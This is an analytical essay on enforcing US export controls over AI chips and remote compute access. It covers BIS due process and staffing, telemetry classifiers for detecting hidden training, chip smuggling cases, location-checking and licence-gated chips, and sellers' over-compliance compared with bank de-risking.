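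In 2020, BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company denied the allegation and sued. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because of the exemption, the court considered only whether BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, not whether the evidence was good. It decided that BIS probably had not exceeded them.

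Officials from several departments choose the companies on the Entity List by majority vote, and they need not warn a company beforehand. A listed company can ask to be removed, but that takes a unanimous vote of the same group of officials, so the review is hardly impartial.

Export law does offer hearings, but mostly to sellers. If BIS wants to fine the Osaka neocloud for an unlawful transfer, it must give the neocloud notice and a chance to defend itself before an administrative law judge. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. The applicant is the company supplying the chips or the compute, so the customer whose project depends on the licence may hear about the refusal secondhand.

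Companies keep some protection even under an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Constitution still guarantees due process. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned American company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have let the company see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

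The same court recently applied that principle to the Pentagon's public list of Chinese military companies. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote the opinion in a case brought by Hesai, a technology company challenging its listing. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the decision requires the government to notify a company, disclose the unclassified material and let the company answer in writing before applying such a label, unless the government can show a particular need for haste. In a related D.C. Circuit (2026) case, the drone maker DJI, which the Pentagon had listed twice without advance notice, won only in part, and Garcia sent the case back for further proceedings.

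An official would probably treat the Denver drug-design start-up more fairly than its cloud provider would. If BIS ordered the suspension and the start-up had a constitutionally protected interest, the start-up could claim a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A court might allow the hearing to take place after the suspension if BIS proved an emergency.

The startup that moved from Shenzhen to Singapore would gain much less. It has no presence in the United States, so it probably has no constitutional rights there, and Congress has blocked the usual way to challenge such decisions in court. It might at least learn which official made the decision and on what legal ground, while a private provider need not tell it who decided or why.

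A mistake by BIS can also do more damage than a mistake by one provider, because the Entity List binds every seller of US goods. A customer that trusts neither BIS nor the providers to be careful might therefore reasonably prefer to have several companies enforce the rules.

### Whether BIS has the people

BIS is small for the work it already has. In recent years it has had fewer than 600 employees to deal with everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, as well as AI chips. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than the $303 million requested for 2026. In 2024, it had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries newly subject to chip licences.

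The agency has also struggled to process licence applications on time. An executive order from 1995 gives agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck amid turmoil at the agency. A renter can't wait indefinitely while a provider holds 1,000 chips idle, so a licence that never arrives has much the same effect as a refusal, without anyone having to give reasons.

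How many more people BIS would need depends mainly on how many customers the rule covers. As a rough illustration, take 300 foreign data center operators with ten customers each that are near or above the compute threshold. If tracing one customer's ownership takes 40 hours and an official works 1,800 hours a year:

3,000 customers × 40 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 67 officials

The officials would cost about $17 million a year, or 7% of the 2026 budget, at $250,000 each including overheads. But if each operator had 100 customers to check, BIS would need about 670 officials, more than its whole staff. Public enforcement therefore looks affordable for a rule about very large clusters but unrealistic for one like the 2024 proposal.

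Even the smaller team would only know who the customers were. It would still depend on the operator to report how many chips each customer used and to disconnect a customer when officials decided to act. The government could avoid that dependence with chips that officials can disable remotely, but Nvidia opposes building them.

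## How well the firms can find and stop violators

Private enforcement works only if companies can tell violators from ordinary customers. A provider can fail by missing a front company, which leaves the rule unenforced, or by suspecting too many customers, which punishes innocent ones. Some evidence now exists on how often each mistake would happen.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined what large and small compute providers record about their customers and how easily a customer could falsify it.

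| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
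| Code and training data | Normally no | Not applicable |

A provider can use power and network traffic readings to infer what type of work a customer is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask customers to declare what they plan to run, automatically compare the declaration with these readings, and investigate when the result is unclear.

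But the Denver start-up's drug-design model and a military laboratory's model of the same size could look much alike from outside. A power meter also can't show where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which matters most under the remote access rule. The provider has to rely on names and documents for that.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means identifying a type of computing from such readings. In research that Heim and colleagues reviewed in 2024, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI models of ten designs from one another or from other work. But in those studies the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify.

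In a broader test, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that each chip reports, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and mislabeled about 3% of the other work as training.

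Training stands out because a model in training does about three times as much computation on the same amount of text as one that is only producing answers. The extra computation is needed to work out how to adjust the model's weights. A customer can spread it out or do less of it, but cannot train a model without it.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings and used a new disguise. It was at least 99.6% when the disguised training was spread over several chips. However, the largest machines tested had eight chips, while a cluster must have hundreds before the remote access rule applies.

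The method also assumes that nobody tampers with the measurements. A customer that only rents chips usually can't tamper with them, because the provider controls the machine. But a data center operator could send false readings to a chip maker or an official. The study is therefore stronger evidence that providers can check their customers than that anyone else can check the providers.

Two other studies tried to avoid that problem with sensors that the operator doesn't control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed training by 28% to 69%, and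 tested each disguise against a detector trained on the others. The detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule aimed at it.

A probe on every chip would be expensive to install and guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. Chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In simulations, a program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise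 also required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off their detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may grow more alike as developers improve models through fine-tuning and let them compute for longer before answering. Rules that treat the two differently assume that they look different, so the distinction may become less useful.

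None of these classifiers distinguishes training a recommender system from training a language model, which a provider would need to do to check the exception in the remote access rule. A provider can use them to detect that a customer has misdescribed its work, but it still has to find out why.

### Why most alarms could be false

A check with a low error rate can still accuse mostly innocent customers if violators are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute providers have 10,000 large customers and 20 of them are violators. A check catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 2% of the other customers:

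20 × 0.95 = 19 violators flagged

9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 innocent customers flagged

The check classifies about 98% of customers correctly, but only about 9% of those it flags have done anything wrong. This is why Heim and colleagues worried about a 5% error rate, which could produce about 500 false alarms here.

A provider can improve these odds by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a customer, checking flagged customers again by another method, or screening only customers that already seem risky.

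| Method | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of all 10,000 customers | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| The same check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| A second, equally accurate check of everyone flagged | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| One check of 500 risky customers, including all 20 violators | 19 | 10 | 66% |

The second row is optimistic, because a check that demands stronger evidence usually misses more violators. The third row holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, so looking again at the Denver start-up's shared director would not count as the second check. The last row depends on somebody choosing the 500 customers well.

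Repeating a check can flag more innocent customers. If a provider ran the check with the 2% false-alarm rate every month and the errors were independent, about 22% of innocent customers, or more than 2,100 companies, would receive at least one false alarm in a year. The provider would do better to combine the evidence before deciding, as Kimpson and colleagues did when they collected a day of readings and kept false alarms to 0.1% per run.

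The result also depends heavily on how common violations are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 customers were violators, about 92% of the customers flagged by the original check would be violators. A weak check is good enough for a provider that only questions the customers it flags, but a provider that refused them all would turn away 200 lawful customers to stop 19 violators in the first example.

### Smuggled chips

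Companies also miss real violators. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The case concerned servers made by Super Micro, an American company. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips, or somewhat fewer given the cost of the rest of each server. That is about 100 times the 758 H100s that bring a data center under the remote access rule.

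The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on November 16 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. If prosecutors prove their cases, these figures will be a minimum for the amount of smuggling, since they exclude whatever investigators have not found. One way to estimate the total is to compare the chips shipped to a country with those that inspectors can find in its data centers. This would give only a rough estimate, because missing chips may be in storage or in an undisclosed building.

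The joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed the same month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

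Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia therefore took at least five months to rule out further sales. After Huang learned of the investigation, Nvidia also found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Huang said the company was still learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are."

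Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia has found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia could still have paused sales while it waited for answers. Someone who objects to the Denver start-up's suspension could argue that Nvidia was right not to cut off a customer on suspicion alone, but blocking inspections is a much better reason for suspicion than sharing one director.

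On this timeline, officials identified Megaspeed as a suspect, and Nvidia acted after officials asked for records. That counts against the idea that sellers are well placed to find violators first. It also shows officials and the seller working together, since Nvidia had the sales records and could stop supplying Megaspeed without a court order.

The official account may be too favorable to the officials. A week before the joint statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but their statement did not mention the lawyer. If the report is right, moving enforcement from companies to the government would not remove the companies' influence over it.

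Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Both can be true, because a later buyer can divert a chip without Nvidia knowing. In that case, Nvidia's compliance would protect it from a penalty without stopping the smuggling.

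### When the seller profits from the sale

A company that checks its own buyers loses money when it finds a violator. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, asked whether the country could trust companies with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

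The incentive also changes with the profit at stake. For the Denver start-up's provider, a 6% chance of a fine was enough to justify suspending the account. Now suppose a chip maker can sell $1 billion of chips to a neocloud at a profit of $600 million. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale:

$600 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.30

If the chip maker considers only the fine, it refuses the sale when the chance of being fined exceeds 30%. If officials catch just one smuggler in five, selling to a buyer it knows is a smuggler carries only a 20% chance of a fine, so the chip maker never refuses. The same penalty can therefore make a cloud provider too strict with a small customer and a chip maker too lenient with a large buyer.

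The risk of prison, an export ban or stricter laws pushes the chip maker to be cautious. But these risks depend on someone discovering the violation, and because liability depends on what a seller knew, sellers have a reason not to ask too many questions. The legal rule against deliberate ignorance helps only if investigators can later show what the seller chose not to ask.

Personal interests can also distort a check. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He denied sharing sensitive company information with her, and there is no public evidence that the relationship delayed Nvidia's decision. Still, a bank would not normally let an employee with such a relationship vet the customer, and an independent inspector would have made it easier to determine whether the relationship had any effect.

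### Checking where a chip is

Refusing to sell does not help once a smuggler has the chips. Under one proposal, the chips would provide proof after the sale that they are still in the country the exporter declared.

In the most technical version, a trusted computer in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

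maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away along the cable. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't reduce its travel time below that minimum.

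A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the cable may take a long route. A chip may not reply at all if its owner has disconnected it from the internet for security reasons. Officials would have to decide whether to treat silence as a sign of smuggling, which again risks false alarms. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

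The method's main limitation is that it locates the chip, not the person using it. If a company in Shenzhen illegally rents chips in Malaysia, the check will correctly place every chip in Malaysia. Location checks could reveal smuggling but would do almost nothing to enforce the remote access rule, because officials would still need the data center to know its customers.

### The Chip Security Act

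Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. The bill would accept facility inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in how much they rely on companies' honesty, because a smuggler can sign a false statement but would need considerable technical skill to fake a chip's fast, signed reply.

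The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to start requiring a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism would have to detect illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should come at random or at very short notice. Otherwise, a data center's operator could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is practical and seems right. The department could probably fix the problem itself, since "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits.

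In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology and so would gain from the bill, wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

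Nvidia also has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which data center operators can choose to install. An honest neocloud could use software like this to show its supplier where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

The bill was not yet law in early December. In mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on December 3 Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. One would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably in the same package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might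 have to bargain.

### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can only reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but a chip that needs a renewable licence could also stop working once the licence expires. Rahman and Tajdari mention a proposal of this kind by the researcher James Petrie, in which the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) checks the licence without an internet connection.

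Such a system could work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and a public key, which lets the chip check signatures but not create them.
2. A licensing body uses the matching private key to sign a licence for that chip, allowing, for example, 90 days of work.
3. The firmware checks the signature and counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner enters a new one.

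If chips needed short-term licences to run, a smuggled chip would lose its value within months, even if nobody knew where it was. Licences would also remove the main limit on refusing to supply a buyer, which is that the buyer's installed chips keep running. Suppose a neocloud has 20,000 chips whose 90-day licences expire at evenly spread times. If the licensing body stopped renewing them, half the chips would be idle after 45 days and all of them after 90. The body would not need to issue an order or give a reason, and a backlog of applications would have the same effect as a refusal.

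The effects therefore depend on who holds the private key. If Nvidia held it, the company could shut down data centers it has already supplied, as well as refuse new sales as it can now. If the US government held it, officials could enforce a decision without a company's help, but every foreign buyer would depend on Washington to keep its machines running. Several parties could share control of the key so that none could act alone. Whoever held it would have to protect it extremely well, because a thief could use it to license smuggled chips indefinitely.

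Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches", because a built-in way to disable them would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. A licence that expires is harder to abuse than a remote off switch, because an attacker can't stop a chip before its current licence runs out. But the owner still can't use the chip if renewals stop, so the objection that someone else controls it remains.

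China reacted before any such law had passed. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, contained features for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Buyers in other countries may have the same worry, and a requirement that makes American chips easier to disable gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

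## Whether firms refuse more customers than the law requires

Export law punishes a firm for serving the wrong customer but not for refusing a lawful one. A cautious firm that can't reliably tell violators from lawful customers therefore has a financial reason to refuse both.

### When refusing pays

A firm that cares only about money refuses a customer when:

chance of a violation × penalty > profit lost by refusing

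Suppose a neocloud would earn $2 million from a customer, and a violation would cost it $300 million. It refuses whenever it thinks the chance of a violation is above about 0.67%:

$2 million ÷ $300 million ≈ 0.0067

Both figures are invented, though Compute Law Blog notes that recent export enforcement actions have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine of twice the contract's value would be far less than $300 million, so a loss that large would have to come from many violations or, more likely, from losing access to chips.

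If the neocloud's estimates are accurate, 100 customers that each carry a 1% risk include about 99 lawful ones. The neocloud refuses all 100.

It could investigate them instead. Say a customer carries a 2% risk, and a $100,000 investigation catches nine violators in ten without wrongly accusing anyone. The neocloud's expected gain or loss then depends on how much the customer is worth:

| Choice | Customer worth $2 million in profit | Customer worth $200,000 in profit |
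|---|---|---|
| Serve without checking | −$4 million | −$5.8 million |
| Investigate, then serve if cleared | +$1.26 million | −$0.5 million |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The neocloud investigates the large customer but refuses the small one without investigating, because the small customer brings in less profit while the penalty stays the same. A fixed penalty is realistic for an export ban, but less so for a fine tied to the value of the contract.

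The profit in the formula is what the firm loses by refusing, which may be much less than what it would earn from the sale. A chip seller with a waiting list can sell the same chips to the next buyer. If that buyer would bring in $1.9 million instead of $2 million, refusing the first one costs the seller only $100,000, so it refuses at any risk of a fine above 0.03%. The chip maker that would tolerate a 30% risk had no other buyer for its chips. Sellers should therefore be strictest during a shortage and less strict when chips are plentiful.

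### Nvidia's conditions before the rule

Nvidia was turning buyers away months before the remote access rule. It had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers failed the first review, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Most of the companies affected were neoclouds. Nvidia removed the companies that failed from its list of approved buyers but let them reapply after making changes.

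Some of these removals may have enforced the existing limits on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia also seems to have reviewed companies individually, since it sent inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. But a company can fail a review because it is a front or because its paperwork is poor, and nobody has published a breakdown of the reasons. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* notes that an honest Malaysian operator might fail because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and that Nvidia has not published its criteria for readmission.

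Nvidia's demand that cloud companies sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms was broader, and was the first of its kind from Nvidia. The Financial Times reported it on November 3, citing five people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The condition applied only to new contracts.

Nvidia's sales and regional teams told customers worldwide, by word of mouth over several months, to sell at least 51% of their data center services to non-Chinese clients, and were responsible for monitoring compliance, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026). With nothing in writing, a cloud company could not check whether "services" meant revenue or chips, or whether a Singapore firm with Chinese founders counted as Chinese. A careful company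 would probably have taken less Chinese business than Nvidia allowed.

The 51% condition preceded the remote access rule, and no law required it at the time. Nvidia may have been anticipating new controls or trying to make them seem unnecessary, but it has not given its reasons. When the news agency AFP asked about the report, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it and said in a statement that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." That is an argument for selling to more foreign data centers, but it does not explain why Nvidia would limit whom they may serve.

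Some cloud companies would have struggled to comply with Nvidia's instruction. According to Sputnik, a Singapore group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quoted the group as saying "It will definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced the instruction strictly.

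The Singapore data center company DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). If a cloud company earned the same share from Chinese customers and had to bring its whole business under the cap without dropping any of them, its other revenue would have to more than double, from $31 to about $72 for every $69 of Chinese revenue.

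### After November 19

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the remote access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster. Firms had little time to work out which customers they could keep.

By November 26, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply any neocloud that would rent the chips' capacity to Chinese companies. CNBC's report did not establish how many sellers were doing this or whether Nvidia had asked them to. Nvidia and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to CNBC, according to Stan.

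The sellers' ban went further than the rule, which applies only above a certain amount of compute, exempts commercial recommender systems and lets operators apply for licences. Suppose the Osaka neocloud wants to rent 50 H100s to a games studio in Chengdu. That is less than 7% of the threshold, so the neocloud needs no licence. But if it went ahead, the sellers would still stop supplying it with new chips.

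Still, a seller has practical reasons to rule out Chinese tenants entirely. If it allowed small ones, it would have to judge whether they might grow, whether several should be counted together and whether a linked site in another city pushed the total over the threshold. A seller liable for what it knows may prefer a promise of no Chinese tenants, which is easier to write into a contract. The ban saves the seller this work, and the lawful business lost is mostly that of other firms.

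On the same day, the Financial Times reported the halt in server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The newspaper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was temporary, and none of the companies immediately commented (The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). Two days later, an industry insider told Yicai that the halt was temporary (Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*).

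The rule required most of this halt, because most shipments to those four countries now need a licence. The exceptions were chips for companies with US headquarters and certain shipments already on their way, which had until December 21 to arrive. Pausing exempt orders for a week or two while lawyers identified them would be ordinary caution, but refusing them for months would be over-compliance.

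Brazil came under the same licence requirement, but reports of the halt named only the four Asian countries. Nvidia may have had few Brazilian orders to stop.

Confusion about the rule probably added to the caution. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The rule's 90-day deadline applies only to operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold, but the article describes it as a deadline for cloud providers in the region to prove that their end users are not restricted companies. A manager who relied on the article might drop tenants whom the rule allows.

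### Loans, prices and cancelled business

Lenders also pulled back, although the rule's licence requirement is not directed at them. Banks suspended about $500 million in loans to the company Aolani for a project that Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) describes as linked to ByteDance. Yicai Global reported that lenders, citing due diligence, had delayed loans to a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients.

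Export regulations forbid anyone to finance a deal they know involves a violation, so the banks had some legal reason to hesitate. They also had a commercial reason, because a data center that loses its main tenant may not repay its debts. But a bank could hesitate for either reason without knowing whether the tenant's work was lawful. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, which the rule exempts, so a bank that freezes a loan because the tenant is ByteDance may be stopping work that needs no licence.

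Bloomberg reported on November 25 that the curbs had halted billions of dollars of data center deals, according to SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026). Owners put thousands of B300s up for sale, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms. Asian operators began seeking American customers, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month, Stan reported.

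The lower prices benefit any renter that providers will still accept. They also make refusals more expensive, because a neocloud with idle chips has no other customers waiting to rent them. If firms follow the financial incentive, some should become less strict about whom they accept in the coming months, unless their suppliers' conditions prevent it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is the only published total, but it can't measure over-compliance because it combines delays with cancellations, and business that the rule forbids without a licence with business that firms abandoned out of caution. A ByteDance training cluster of 20,000 chips and a Malaysian hospital's server order would both count towards it. The hospital's seller needs a licence too, so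 the rule might require even that delay.

### What happened in banking

Banks have worked under similar duties for much longer. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records and report certain transactions, and since 2003 they have also had to run formal programs to identify customers. Over-compliance in banking is called de-risking, which the US Treasury defines as indiscriminately ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers instead of analyzing and managing each customer's risk.

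The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for de-risking along the Mexican border in *Derisking along the Southwest Border* (2018). It surveyed banks and estimated that 80% of those in the border region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering because those customers attracted heavier oversight. A statistical analysis of branch closures found that counties were more likely to lose branches if they had a higher money laundering risk or were younger, richer or more urban. The survey comes closest to measuring the motive, because it asked banks why they had refused. But a bank might limit an account after finding real warning signs, so the 80% includes some refusals that a regulator would have approved.

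Small money transfer companies were among those that lost accounts. For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), the GAO interviewed 12 such companies that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost bank relationships in the previous ten years, and nine had resorted to moving money outside the banking system, for example by cash courier. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this was. A World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015 covered 82 money transfer companies, and 28% of them could no longer get banking services. Among their agents, often small shops, 45% could not.

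Banks also dropped other banks. A correspondent bank handles payments in its own country for a foreign bank that has no branch there. For *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks. About half of the authorities and three quarters of the large banks reported a decline in these relationships. Dropping a foreign bank affects everyone who banks with it, much as a chip seller's refusal to supply a neocloud affects the neocloud's customers.

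Charities had trouble too, though they rarely lost their accounts. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), Eckert, Guinane and Hall surveyed a random sample of 305 American charities that worked abroad. Two thirds had had some difficulty, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees or unusual requests for documents, while only 6% reported a closed account. 42% said they sometimes carried cash when they couldn't send money another way. A random sample makes this better evidence than a collection of complaints, although charities with problems may have been more willing to respond.

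These studies rely on self-reports. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) instead uses payment records to examine what happened when an international body placed a country on its "greylist" of places with weak controls on money laundering. Greylisting doesn't forbid any payments, but the number arriving in the country fell by up to 10%. Some of the missing payments may have been criminal. Even so, the result suggests that naming a country as risky changes how banks treat it, which is relevant to the five countries BIS has now named.

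Regulation was one cause of de-risking, but the Treasury concluded in its *De-risking Strategy* (2023), after consulting banks, regulators and affected customers, that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. Small money transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with few transactions were affected most. These customers bring in little money and cost a lot to check, like the neocloud's $200,000 customer.

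None of these studies measured what share of refused customers the law would have allowed, because the researchers could not see the banks' evidence against each customer. But the studies suggest that over-compliance can last long after firms have had time to learn a rule, since banks were still refusing whole categories of customers more than 40 years after the Bank Secrecy Act. Government pressure such as Operation Choke Point may have made the problem worse, and fair-access rules for banks came later in response.

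A customer renting 1,000 chips brings a cloud provider far more revenue than a charity's account brings a bank, so the provider can afford to investigate the customer instead of refusing it. But a chip seller in a shortage loses almost nothing by refusing a good customer, unlike a bank with spare capacity, which loses money. This suggests that chip sellers will over-comply more than large cloud companies, and chip sellers' refusals also affect the most people.

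### Whether it is a fair price

Supporters of strict enforcement can accept all of this and still think the refusals worthwhile. A wrongly refused customer loses time and money, but a military laboratory's finished model cannot be taken back. If each of the 99 lawful customers in the 1% group loses $500,000, stopping the one violator costs them $49.5 million in total. That might be worth it if the violator was building an AI system to attack power grids, but not if it was a carmaker without a licence.

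They can also point to how many restricted chips have escaped the controls. *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis's report on the new controls, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026). That is roughly enough power for 1.1 million H100s. The report also notes that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the gap arises because China counts where a server was made, while Taiwan counts where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

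The category also includes ordinary servers, which China may lawfully buy. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers contain AI chips because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the criminal cases.

This evidence supports some of November's refusals better than others. If servers sent to Malaysia often continue to China, it is reasonable to halt shipments to Malaysia while officials review the buyers. The evidence supports the sellers' ban much less, because the Osaka neocloud's 50 chips stay in Osaka, where anyone can count them.

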